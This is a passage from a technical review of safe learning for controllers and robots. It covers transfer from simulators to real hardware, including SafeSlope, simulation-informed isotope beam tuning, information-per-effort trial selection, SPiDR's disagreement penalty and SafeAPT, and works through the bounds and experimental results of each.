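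where β_m^(1/2) is a separate confidence factor for the slopes. In the one-trial example, let the grid points be 0.3 apart and both factors 2. The setting at 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.80. The predicted value falls by 0.18 on the way to 0.6, and σ_Δ is 0.27, so the condition gives 0.80 − 0.18 − 0.54 = 0.08. The setting at 0.6 passes, with less to spare than the 0.13 that the ordinary confidence bound gives.

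This order always holds when both rules use the current predictions and the same factor. The uncertainty at x′ cannot exceed the uncertainty at x plus σ_Δ, so SafeSlope never accepts a setting that the ordinary bound rejects. Its extra margin comes from the same model and adds no new information. If the length-scale is too long, the model also underestimates the slopes, and the margin may be too small.

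Source data enter through the autoregressive model. The theorem on search time says that the learner finds a setting within ε of the best reachable one, with high probability, after the smallest number of trials t that satisfies

$$\frac{t}{\tilde\gamma_t\,\beta_t}\;\ge\;\frac{C\,(R+1)}{\epsilon^2},\qquad \tilde\gamma_t=0.79\,\max_{m}\sum_{i}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m_i\lambda_i}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

Here R is the number of grid settings the learner can reach, C depends on the overall variance and the noise, and the m_i are whole numbers that add up to t, the number of trials. The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the residual's covariance matrix and are proportional to the residual's variance. A simulator with a smaller residual therefore lowers γ̃, the bound on how much is left to learn, and shortens the search. The theorem again assumes noiseless simulations.

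Reducing the residual's variance helps only slowly, because the eigenvalues are inside a logarithm. With a noise variance of 0.0001, as in the experiment by Lau and colleagues, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes ln(10,001), or 9.2, and an eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so making the residual's variance a hundred times smaller only halves that term. The bound is also far too high to use for planning. With an overall variance of 1, 99 reachable settings and a tolerance of 0.1, it exceeds 160,000 trials even if γ̃ is only 1.

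Lau and colleagues tested SafeSlope in simulation on a controller with two gains. They built the design model from 12 snapshots of the true system's behaviour and averaged the results over ten runs of 150 trials each. With the design model, SafeSlope stopped accumulating losses from poor trials after about 25 trials. It also ran fewer unsafe trials on average than SafeSlope without the model or a simpler learner that tries the most uncertain setting the ordinary bound allows.

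Unsafe trials still occurred, although the confidence factor started at 4.3 and would reach 6.2 by the last trial. With a factor that large, a poorly fitting model is a more likely cause than bad luck. The proof also intersects each confidence interval with all the earlier ones, whereas Lau and colleagues used only the current intervals in the experiment, which gave better results.

### Where the first safe settings come from

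Lau and colleagues start the real system at the design model's optimum, but their proof of safety assumes that this setting is safe. If it is unsafe on the real machine, the first trial breaks the limit and every later step outwards relies on a false assumption.

In their example the step looks harmless. The design model's best gains are about 0.34 and −0.14, and the true system is also stable with them: a disturbance eventually shrinks by about half at each time step. But a larger error in the model can make the same step dangerous. Suppose a machine's deviation from its set point grows by a factor of 1.2 at each time step without control, and the controller subtracts the deviation multiplied by a gain. If the design puts no penalty on control effort, the best gain in the design model is 1.2, which removes the deviation at once. If the real actuator is twice as strong as the design model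 assumes, the same gain turns a deviation of 1 into 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, and the oscillation grows.

Running the first trial at the design model's optimum has a better justification than the one the paper gives. In the paper's problem, a single cost function measures both performance and safety, so the model's optimum is also the setting it predicts to be safest. When performance and safety are separate quantities, the optimum can be a poor first trial. An engine, for example, may run most efficiently close to its temperature limit. Engineers who must start from a simulator should first try the setting with the largest predicted safety margin and optimize performance later.

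Even then, they have to assume a correlation, because they can't estimate it before the first real trial. If the simulator's safest setting lies three standard deviations above the threshold, it passes with a factor of 2 as long as the correlation is above 0.55. Lau and colleagues did not test this kind of start in their experiment. They supplied ten different starting sets of three settings each, and suggest that simulated data and input limits could guide the choice of starting settings in practice.

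Most other work also assumes that a safe starting point is known. Fiedler and colleagues note that SafeOpt assumes at least one input is known to be safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts its benchmark runs from a random safe point. Such tests measure how well a learner expands from a safe setting, but not how well it finds one.

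For a machine already in service, the best source is its current operation, because its usual settings have been measured on the real machine, even if they perform poorly. König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, keep the known safe settings as a fallback throughout the run and use operators' knowledge when the model finds no safe setting, which can happen when conditions change and old measurements become less informative. For a new machine with no operating record, the options are a simulator, an earlier unit or an expert's judgment, and the first trial will be the first check on whichever is used.

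### When a trial only passes or fails

The methods so far need a number that shows how close each trial came to the limit, but some machines report only whether the trial passed. *Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) covers such a case at a planned facility of the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre. A proton beam will strike a target and produce radioactive isotopes, and eight voltages will focus the isotopes into a second beam and help separate out contaminants. If this isotope beam touches the walls, it contaminates the equipment. Instruments can measure its width at only a few points, so operators learn whether the beam arrived but not how close it came to the walls.

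A pass/fail signal gives no warning near the limit. A Gaussian process can learn to predict the probability of failure from such signals, but until a trial fails, it classifies the whole space as safe. The learner therefore has to fail to find the limit, and in a one-dimensional illustration it needed four failures to do so.

The simulation-informed method replaces most of the pass/fail signals with numbers from a simulator. It uses a version of SafeOpt to pick a setting, runs it on the target and then records one of three values:

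- If the trial fails, the method records the limit itself.
- If the trial passes and the simulator agrees, it records the simulated distance from the limit.
- If the trial passes although the simulator predicts a failure, it records the Gaussian process's own prediction for that setting.

An ordinary Gaussian process then fits these numbers, and its predictions worsen gradually as the learner approaches the limit. The third rule stops the simulator from ruling out settings that work on the real system. However, it gives the model its own prediction as if it were a measurement. This leaves the prediction unchanged but shrinks the uncertainty around the setting more than a pass alone justifies.

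The facility is not yet operating, so the tests used a computer model of it. Each method had 50 runs of 80 trials, starting from ten safe voltage combinations that imitated an operator's rough tuning. All the methods needed about 25 trials to reach the required beam quality. The simulation-informed method had a median of 2 failures per run, compared with 10 and 11.5 for two standard pass/fail models. It had no failures in 16% of its runs, compared with 2% and 4% for the other two.

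The confidence factor in these runs was 5.5. If the model were right, that would allow about one failure in 50 million trials for a single limit, so the failures must have come from errors in the model. Raising the factor still helped. In tests of ten runs each, the median number of failures fell from 8 with a factor of 2 to 2 with a factor of 5.5. Moving the safety threshold inwards by 10% did not reduce failures, and it lengthened the search from 26 trials to 44. These settings came from tests of the simulation-informed method alone, which may have given that method an advantage in the comparison.

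In the main comparison, the simulator was identical to the stand-in for the real machine, so running it before each trial and skipping any setting that failed in simulation would have prevented every failure. The method runs the simulator only after each trial, and only at the setting just tried, so it misses much of the information an accurate simulator could provide. The paper suggests improving the method by using simulations beforehand to identify potentially safe regions, and by using a multi-fidelity model.

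In further runs, the researchers gave the simulated beam a different initial shape from the real one by adding random errors to the three numbers that describe the shape. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.15, the simulation-informed method still had the lowest median number of failures, even for the worst of ten draws. At 0.25, it lost this advantage in the worst case, with a median of 10 failures against 9.5 and 12 for the pass/fail models. In that case, a quarter of its runs had at least 21 failures, against 15 and 17 for the pass/fail models. Small random errors in the voltages, equivalent to about 35 volts, did not change the median.

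Operators could find out which case applies before adjusting any of the eight voltages. A scanner near the start of the beamline can measure the beam's shape, and operators commonly run a scan before tuning. They could then compare the measured shape with the one in the simulator and decide whether to use simulated distances.

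## Deciding between a simulated and a real trial when tuning a controller

In the isotope study, the learner ran the simulator once after each real trial. Many simulators are fast enough to run at any time, so the learner has to choose between a simulated trial and a real one before every step. A simulated trial cannot damage the machine, but it reproduces only part of the machine's behaviour.

### Information per unit of effort

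Marco and colleagues proposed a rule for this choice. Each trial returns a cost, a number that is lower when the controller works better, and the learner looks for the setting with the lowest cost on the real machine. It keeps a probability for every setting that this is the best one. The entropy H of these probabilities is high while many settings are still in the running and falls as the probability concentrates on one. The learner estimates how much each possible trial would reduce the entropy, divides by the effort, and runs the trial with the highest result:

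$$\underset{x,\; i\in\{\text{sim},\,\text{real}\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta H_i(x)\right]}{t_i}$$

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy, and the effort tᵢ can stand for time, wear or money. Marco and colleagues set tᵢ to 1 second for a simulation and 30 seconds for an experiment. The learner therefore chooses a simulation if it yields more than one thirtieth of the information that the best real trial would give. Without the division by tᵢ, the learner would always choose the real machine. An inaccurate effort value does limited harm. If it overstates the effort of a simulation, the learner runs more experiments than necessary but still finds the best setting.

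The entropy has no simple formula, but the variance gives a rough idea of how the rule behaves. If source and target have a task correlation of ρ, a noiseless simulation removes a share ρ² of the variance of the real value at that setting, and a noiseless real trial removes all of it. If a simulation takes 1 second and a real trial takes 30, the simulation removes more variance per second, and so is the better first trial, whenever ρ² exceeds 1/30. This requires a correlation above only 0.18, so even a poor simulator is worth running. If a simulation took 60% as long as a real trial, the correlation would have to exceed 0.77.

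A simulation is less useful once the learner has run it. With a correlation of 0.8, a simulation removes 64% of the variance at its setting, and a real trial there can remove only the remaining 36%, or 1.2% per second. The learner will keep simulating other settings until the best remaining simulation removes less than 1.2% per second. It therefore runs many simulations in a row, with an occasional real trial.

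Overestimating the correlation between the simulator and the real system distorts this choice too. A learner that assumes a correlation of 0.95 expects a real trial after the simulation to remove about 10% of the original variance. If the correlation is really 0.5, the trial would remove 75%. The learner therefore delays the real trials that would reveal that the simulator is poor.

### The cart-pole experiment

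Marco and colleagues tested the rule in 2017 on a cart that moves along a track to balance a pole, and describe this as the first use of such a method for tuning controllers. They used the manufacturer's model of the device as the simulator. The learner tuned two numbers, which a standard design method converted into the controller's four gains. Each experiment lasted 30 seconds. The learner linked the simulator and the real device with the hierarchical model, in which the real cost is the simulated cost plus a residual.

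In the run described in detail, the learner first ran nine simulations, which showed where controllers were unstable. It then ran one experiment, three more simulations and a second experiment before stopping. The procedure was repeated ten times and compared with a learner that used only experiments.

| Average over ten runs | With simulator | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 2.7 | 3.5 |
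| Simulations | 11.9 | 0 |
| Total trial time | 93 s | 105 s |
| Runs without a stabilising controller | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The total time with the simulator is 2.7 × 30 + 11.9 × 1, or about 93 seconds, only 12% less than the 105 seconds without it. More importantly, the final controllers found with the simulator had a 33% lower cost on average, and all of them kept the pole upright, while four of the ten runs without it failed. With ten runs per method, however, a difference in failures that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The 33% also depends on how the comparison scored failures. A run without a stabilising controller counted as 0.06, about three times the cost of the good controller from the detailed run (0.0194).

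The learner also did not have to estimate how good its simulator was, because Marco and colleagues chose the kernel parameters from initial experiments and then kept them fixed. Their values imply a correlation of only 0.2, so a simulation could remove 4% of the variance at a setting. That is just above one thirtieth, so the result is encouraging for engineers with mediocre simulators. But it doesn't show how the rule performs when the learner has to estimate the correlation during the run.

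### What protected the hardware

Two measures limited the harm from bad controllers. The first was a backup controller, which balanced the pole between experiments and took over whenever a trial ended or became unstable. It performed poorly but kept the pole up. The second was a pessimistic prior. The model predicted by default that an untested setting would perform as badly as an unstable controller, so unexplored regions looked unattractive until data improved the prediction.

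The prior discouraged trials in unknown regions but did not rule them out, and the backup controller took over only after a trial had gone wrong, so neither was a safety constraint. Marco and colleagues do not report the total number of trials that broke the limits. The reduction in real trials therefore does not show that the trials were safer.

Engineers could count the risk of failure as part of a trial's effort. If a failure takes ten minutes to repair and has a probability of 10%, the expected effort of a 30-second trial rises to 90 seconds. The learner would then run risky trials less often, but it would still choose one that it expected to give more than three times as much information as a safe trial. A safety constraint would rule out the setting regardless of how much information a trial there might give.

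### Tuning 24 parameters in small steps

Searching the whole range of settings becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr and colleagues, 2024) instead improves an existing policy step by step. Its algorithm estimates the slope of the robot's performance at the current policy, which shows which way to change the parameters.

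1. The learner runs simulations near the current policy, choosing those that most reduce the uncertainty about the slope on the real robot.
2. When another simulation would hardly reduce that uncertainty, it switches to the robot.
3. Once the next step is likely enough to improve real performance, it changes the policy and goes back to the simulator.

The learner may skip the second stage if simulations alone make it confident enough. Suppose the estimated slope has length g and the uncertainty along its direction has a standard deviation of s. Let η be the step size and L a limit on how quickly the slope can change. The probability of an improvement is then at least

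$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-L\eta/2)\,g}{s}\right)$$

with Φ the normal distribution function used earlier. If Lη is 1, a slope of 1.13 with an uncertainty of 0.3 gives 97%, while a slope of 0.14 with an uncertainty of 0.1 gives only 76%. The flatter slope needs more data even though the learner knows it more precisely. Slopes flatten near the best policy, so the last improvements are the most expensive.

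He and colleagues tested this on a Franka robot arm that balanced a pole on its hand while the tip of the pole traced a figure of eight. The policy had 24 parameters, each trial took 20 seconds, and they ran every method five times. The table shows the average number of robot trials needed to reach a given share of the largest possible improvement.

| Share of possible improvement | Robot only | With simulator | Trials saved |
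|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 | 16 | 46 |
| 50% | 90 | 26 | 64 |
| 80% | 132 | 58 | 74 |
| 90% | 175 | 117 | 58 |

The learner with the simulator needed about 19 minutes of robot time to reach 80%, compared with 44 for the learner without one. It gained its whole advantage before that point, then took 59 more trials to go from 80% to 90%, while the other learner took 43. With five runs each, this difference may be chance, but it is consistent with the learner using the simulator much less after eight updates, which He and colleagues attribute to the flatter slopes. A policy tuned with 200 simulations and no robot trials fell well short on the real arm.

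They also tested the method on simulated robots, with up to 70 parameters and an artificial gap between simulator and "real" performance. The method improved fastest at first, but on the tasks with 15 and 25 parameters, a competing local method without a simulator eventually did better. They suspect that their hand-tuned kernel parameters were inaccurate.

On the real arm, each update had to have at least a 95% probability of being an improvement. If 12 updates each only just met this requirement and their errors were independent, there would be a 54% chance that all of them were improvements. The requirement doesn't cover the trials between updates, which test other policies near the current one that may perform worse. Like the cart-pole study, this one had no safety constraint, though a separate controller kept the pole balanced throughout. The researchers plan to add constraints in future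 work.

### A car on a test track

Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, ran all their simulations before the real laps. They tuned six parameters of the steering controller of a Volkswagen Golf GTI following a planned path around an oval track. They scored each group of settings by combining the errors in position and heading with a penalty for abrupt steering. They used the first 40 simulations to explore the whole range of settings and another 40 to search for the best ones. They then combined the simulated data with data from real laps in an autoregressive model.

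The first of the 17 settings tried on the track was the best, with a cost of 0.258, compared with 0.351 for the controller that engineers had tuned by hand on the track and 0.282 for the best one from simulation. This is a good result for a single real trial, but it gives little evidence about learning from real data, because the learner chose that setting from simulations alone and the next 16 trials brought no improvement. The setting also differed greatly from the simulator's best in two of the six parameters, so its success may be partly luck. Zhao and colleagues describe only one tuning run on the car and no comparison run without simulated data.

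The car failed to complete the lap in five of the 17 trials (the 4th, 5th, 7th, 10th and 11th). The paper notes that such parameters could make the car behave unsafely, and describes safe Bayesian optimisation as planned later work. This 29% failure rate, after 80 simulations, shows that a learner can use simulations to improve performance and still run many trials that break a limit.

How a learner records such failures also matters. Zhao and colleagues gave each failed lap a cost of 1, almost three times that of the hand-tuned controller. Stenger and colleagues warn that a Gaussian process needs a smooth transition between successful and failed trials, and that designing a penalty that provides one can take considerable expertise. Marco and colleagues set their penalty only somewhat above the cost of the worst stable controller they had seen, which avoids a large jump. A learner can also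 use the data recorded before the failure, add artificial data points based on pessimistic predictions, or train a separate model to predict failures.

Simulated tests also support the joint model. Zhao and colleagues altered the car's mass, axle position or tyre grip to create inaccurate sources. Averaged over five runs, the autoregressive model found good settings faster than a nonlinear joint model or a learner without source data. A 10% error in tyre grip slowed it noticeably, but it still beat the learner without source data.

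### Simulating first or alternating

Zhao and colleagues run all their simulations first, partly to suit the car industry, where engineers design a controller in simulation and later tune it on a real vehicle. They argue that returning to the simulator throughout tuning, as Marco and colleagues do, conflicts with this way of working. A fixed set of simulations also saves computing time, because the learner factorises the source data only once.

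Whether that order wastes information depends on the number of parameters. With two parameters, a grid of ten values each has 100 settings. At 1 second per simulation, simulating them all takes less time than four of the 30-second experiments, and little remains to simulate afterwards. With six parameters, the same grid has a million settings and would take more than 11 days, so the learner has to guess in advance which regions will matter. If real trials later lead it to other regions, it has little simulated data there unless it can go back to the simulator. He and colleagues avoid this problem by running new simulations around each new policy.

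Marco and colleagues point out that alternating also helps when the simulator's quality is unknown, because the learner can revise its estimate after a real trial and then decide whether more simulations are worthwhile. However, neither they nor He and colleagues compared alternating with a learner that used the same model but did all its simulations first. Their experiments show that adding a simulator helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from alternating. On test tracks, a compromise would be to simulate only the setting used in each real trial, which takes little time.

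Real trials can also improve the simulator. *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep updating with data from the real system. The method replays each real trial on the twin and adjusts the twin's parameters. Some trials serve mainly to measure parameters that are hard to estimate from ordinary operation.

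The method was tested on a numerical model of air flow inspired by wind farms, with a twin that no choice of parameters could make accurate. Searching near the twin's best policy gave the learner an early lead over searches without a twin. It kept that lead when good measurements could widen the search region, but the searches without a twin eventually overtook it when the region was fixed. So a team that simulates first should start in the simulator's best region and let good measurements widen it. In safe learning, the region should widen only as far as the safe set allows.

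*Guided Bayesian Optimization* describes a learner that builds a digital twin from real trials and uses the twin only when its model of real performance is very uncertain. This can work if the twin, built from data on tested controllers, is also accurate for untested ones. The later *Guided Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Data-driven Controller Tuning with Digital Twins* (Nobar, Keller and colleagues, 2025) combines corrected twin simulations with real measurements.

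### Adding a safety constraint

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware papers, all from 2025 or earlier. Sixteen used safe exploration, four combined simulated and real trials, and none did both. The review is not exhaustive (it leaves out the car study, for example), but no hardware study from 2026 appears to have done both. Several methods partly fill this gap.

- *SafeAPT* (2022) learns a collection of policies in simulation, then picks from it for trials on the robot. It considers only policies in the safe set, and updates its models after each trial. The order is fixed, with simulation first.
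- Lübsen and colleagues keep returning to the simulator and apply a safety limit to the main system, but on a fixed schedule, and their method still lacks a hardware test that reports on safety.
- *MF-SCBO* (2026) handles several levels of fidelity and several constraints, but assumes that the constraints are the same at every level. For a simulator, this would mean that its safety boundary is exactly the real one.

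*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* has the strongest recent hardware result with an explicit constraint. Its algorithm, SOOPER, started with a cautious policy trained in a physics simulator and continued learning on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the reward roughly doubled and the car met the safety constraint throughout. The constraint limits the expected total safety cost of a trial, so the car may still have touched a tyre. After the start, SOOPER practised in a model it had learned from the car's own data, rather than choosing between the simulator and the car.

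With a small change, the information rule could include a safety constraint. The learner could simulate any setting but run real trials only within the safe set. The rule would also need to give weight to simulations that might add settings to the safe set, since the original counts only information about the best setting. Such a learner would depend even more on a good estimate of the correlation. If the estimate were too high, the safe set would be too large, and the learner would also be less likely to run the real trials that could correct the estimate.

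## Moving a policy trained in simulation to a real robot

SOOPER's race car started with a policy trained in a simulator, and that policy had to be safe before any data had been collected on the car. Many neural-network policies for robots start this way, so their safety has to come mostly from training in simulation.

### Reward under a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a policy reads the robot's state at each time step, such as its position and speed, then picks an action and receives a reward. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. To handle safety separately, engineers add a second number, the cost, for events they want to avoid. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot with a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its permitted angle, because its legs can then hit each other. For a remote-controlled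 race car, the cost was the car's kinetic energy on contact with an obstacle, so a light touch had a lower cost than a crash, plus 1 for each time step outside the arena.

The learner then looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d$$

where c_t is the cost at step t, C is the expected total cost, d is the budget and J is the same kind of sum for the rewards. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count less. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

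One common training method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight while the cost is over its limit and lowering it otherwise. Another, CRPO, updates the policy to reduce the cost while the estimated cost is over the limit, and to increase the reward otherwise.

The budget limits only the average cost. If it is 5, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine runs and 50 in the tenth still meets it. The safe set used in the earlier sections is stricter because it limits the risk of each trial.

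### How averages hide danger

Domain randomisation means training a policy in many simulators whose physical parameters, such as mass or friction, are set at random. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot. When there is a cost limit, the usual version requires only that the average cost across the simulators stays within that limit.

Suppose a driving policy has a cost of 1 on floors with good grip and 8 on slippery floors, and half of the simulators have each kind of floor. Its average cost across the simulators is 4.5, which is within a budget of 5. But if the real floor is slippery, its cost will be 8.

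The limit can fail even if every simulator is accurate to within a small error. As and colleagues prove this with a system that has three states. From the starting state, the robot moves to either state 1, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or state 2, which brings neither. It can choose a bold action or a cautious one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1 in the simulated probabilities, their example gives these numbers:

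| Action | Chance of state 1 in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance of state 1 | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Each cost is the chance of state 1 multiplied by 9, the discounted sum of all later costs. The budget is 5.4. The learner picks the bold action, which earns more reward and meets the budget in every simulator but exceeds it by 0.9 on the real system. More simulators would not help, because they all have the same error.

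### A penalty for unreliable predictions

As and colleagues start from a bound on how much the real cost can exceed the simulated cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here ξ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator. D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's predictions for the next state and the real outcomes after action a in state s, which is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. L limits how steeply the expected future cost changes between states. The inner average is over the situations the policy meets in the simulator, with more weight on early steps.

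The bound holds because the simulator and the robot differ only in where each step ends. An error of D in the next state changes the future cost by at most L times D, and summing these changes over the run gives the bound.

In the three-state example, the states lie one unit apart on a line. At the start, a tenth of the probability is one unit from where it should be, so D is 0.1 there and 0 elsewhere. L is 10 because the future cost is 10 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. The start has a weight of 0.1 in the inner average, so the second term is (0.9 × 10 / 0.1) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9. The bound is then 6.3, which equals the real cost of the bold action.

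A learner could apply the bound by adding γLD to the cost of each step during training. In the example, this would add 0.9 at the start. The bold action would then cost 6.3 and the cautious one 5.4, so the learner would choose the cautious action. (As and colleagues write the addition with another factor of 1/(1 − γ). That is more than the bound requires, and in this example no policy would meet the budget. It matters little in practice, because engineers tune the size of the penalty anyway.)

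However, nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot. SPiDR, the algorithm that gives the paper its title, uses the disagreement among randomised simulators instead. It changes domain randomisation in one place, the cost:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random parameters and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to n more simulators with other random parameters, and record the next state that each one predicts.
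3. Calculate the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, and add the variances up. The sum is v(s, a).
4. Replace the cost c with c + λv, where the number λ sets the size of the penalty.
5. Train the policy on this higher cost with any algorithm for cost-limited reinforcement learning.

The policy then avoids situations in which small differences in the physics have large consequences. When As and colleagues mapped v for a simulated cart-pole, v generally rose with the force of the action and was highest when the pole was near upright. On three walking tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 added little training time.

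### What the guarantee assumes

SPiDR's safety theorem says that a policy is safe on the real robot if it meets the budget in simulation with a penalty at least as large as the true gap requires. The disagreement v is only an estimate of that gap. As and colleagues justify it with a second bound, which holds for any given state and action with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\xi} D_{\xi}(s,a)\;\le\;k_1 v(s,a)+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{k_3}{n}+k_4\varepsilon$$

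Here k₁ to k₄ are constants, and ε limits how far the real robot and each simulator may be from the average simulator. The whole argument rests on several assumptions:

- At least one policy can meet the budget with the penalty included.
- The expected future cost changes gradually with the state. This is doubtful near an obstacle, where a few millimetres can decide between a miss and a crash.
- The real robot is close to the average simulator in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure becomes infinite if the robot can do something that every simulator rules out.
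- The possible states lie within a bounded region, and the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount.

Adding simulators reduces the two terms that contain n but leaves k₄ε unchanged. A large enough λ can still cover this term because the minimum spread keeps v above zero, but a smaller minimum spread requires a larger λ. The proof also assumes a finite number of possible states, and k₂ and k₃ grow with that number, so eight simulators are far too few to give a useful figure for a real robot. The bound gives a reason to penalize disagreement, but engineers have to find the right λ by testing.

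### Simulators that agree and are still wrong

The variance v measures how much the simulators differ from one another, so it does not reflect an error they all share. For example, suppose simulators of a braking car use grip coefficients between 0.7 and 0.9. At 2 metres per second, they predict stopping distances of 23 to 29 cm. If the real brakes respond a tenth of a second late and no simulator includes this delay, the real car needs about 45 cm with a grip of 0.8. Every prediction is then at least 16 cm too short, although the predictions differ by at most 6 cm.

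Raising λ may correct for the delay at one speed but not at another. Halving the speed from 2 metres per second to 1 makes the range of predicted stopping distances a quarter as wide and the variance a sixteenth as large, but the error from the delay only halves, from 20 cm to 10 cm. If the penalty applied directly to the stopping distance, a λ just large enough at 2 metres per second would correct only an eighth of the error at 1 metre per second.

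A better solution is to randomise the delay too, so that it differs between simulators. Widening the range of a parameter that already varies may achieve nothing. Using domain randomisation alone, As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the car still broke the limit in the test.

In that task, the training simulators all shared the error of leaving out tyre forces, which the test simulator included. SPiDR's policy still met its budget. A likely reason is that the training simulators' predictions differed most when the car drove fast, which is also when tyre forces matter most. Engineers can't count on a shared error mattering most where the simulators' predictions differ most.

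Pure chance also raises the variance. In the three-state example, all the simulators are identical, yet v is about 0.25 at the start because the next state is random. In fact, v is even slightly higher for the cautious action than for the bold one.

### SPiDR on two real robots

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, using five random seeds, and then ran each policy on the real car five times or on the Go1 ten times. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles, and the Go1 had to follow a series of speed commands.

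Policies trained with domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but went far over it on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR's policies also earned more reward, because the domain randomisation policies often drove past the goal. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. The safety results on the Go1 were the same with a different learning algorithm.

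On the car, just lowering the training budget to 7.5 or 0 reduced the real cost but did not bring it under the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm also failed to find a policy that complied. A smaller budget requires the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators' predictions differ.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an earlier method that gives bad outcomes more weight. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison is weak because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which they think is the main reason it fell.

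The number of trials is small. A policy with a one in ten chance of crashing in each trial will get through five trials without a crash 59% of the time. Even after ten trials without a fall, the fall rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Real trials also helped to choose λ. The recommended procedure starts with a large value and lowers it on the robot until the real cost is close to the budget. The first real run can be safe if the starting value is large enough, but choosing a policy this way is not strictly zero-shot transfer.

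Six simulated tasks, ranging from swinging up a pole to making a humanoid walk, provide broader evidence. Most of the test simulators changed something that had been constant in training, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the floor. SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator each exceeded it on at least one. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks, but only SPiDR met the budget on the race-car task. In a further test, a policy given only camera images of a cart-pole also stayed within budget, and the penalty lengthened its training from about 30 minutes to 33.

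### Choosing among finished policies on the robot

*SafeAPT* corrects the simulator's safety predictions with real trials. It uses a collection of policies built in simulation, each for a different goal. In a hockey task, for example, each policy makes a robot arm hit the puck to a different part of the table. The learner divides the table into cells and keeps the safest policy found for each cell, judging each policy by its lowest safety score across several simulated conditions.

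On the real robot, one Gaussian process predicts the reward and another predicts the safety score. Both use the simulated results as their default predictions. For each trial, the learner picks the policy with the largest expected improvement in reward from the safe set.

The hockey policies have 119 parameters, but the Gaussian processes take only the two coordinates of the point where the puck should stop as input. This makes the search small enough for a few real trials. However, the method works only for tasks whose outcome a few numbers can describe, and the learner can pick only from policies in its collection.

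The researchers tested SafeAPT on three simulated tasks and a real Kuka arm. A lander had to hover at 100 metres without dropping below 40, a jointed arm had to avoid four forbidden areas, and the hockey puck had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the table. The results table gives the average number of violations per experiment. Each experiment had 20 trials in simulation and up to 15 on the real arm.

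| Method | Lander | Jointed arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| SafeAPT without learning safety from real trials | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| SafeAPT with policies from one simulated condition | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| Constrained optimisation of the parameters themselves | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

In the second row, preparing for many simulated conditions did not replace feedback from the system itself. The policies had also met the limit in the worst simulated case, but almost four in five simulated hockey shots broke it. The learner kept choosing shots with a high predicted reward, and nothing corrected its safety predictions when the puck slid too far.

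SafeAPT had no safety violations in eight experiments on a real robot, which totaled at most 120 trials. The true violation rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The target was 10 cm from the safety boundary, so the task did test whether the robot stayed within it.

### A shield and a more realistic stage

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) added a stage between the first simulator and the real world. A walking robot had to cross furnished rooms using only colour images from its camera. It first trained in a wide variety of simulated rooms. In the second stage, called Lab, it practised in more specific and realistic settings, where it was supposed to avoid collisions even while learning, before it entered real rooms.

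The robot has two policies, one for reaching the goal and a backup for avoiding obstacles. A third network, the safety critic, estimates how close to failure the robot will get after a proposed action, even if the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. A shield replaces the proposed action with one from the backup policy only when this estimate passes a danger threshold.

Earlier safety critics learned only from whether the robot had crashed. The critic used by Hsu and colleagues also learns from near misses, using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, so it can learn to recognise danger without a crash. They report 4% to 77% fewer violations than earlier safe methods during Lab training, and up to 38% fewer in testing. Because the range is so wide, the benefit in a new setting may be small.

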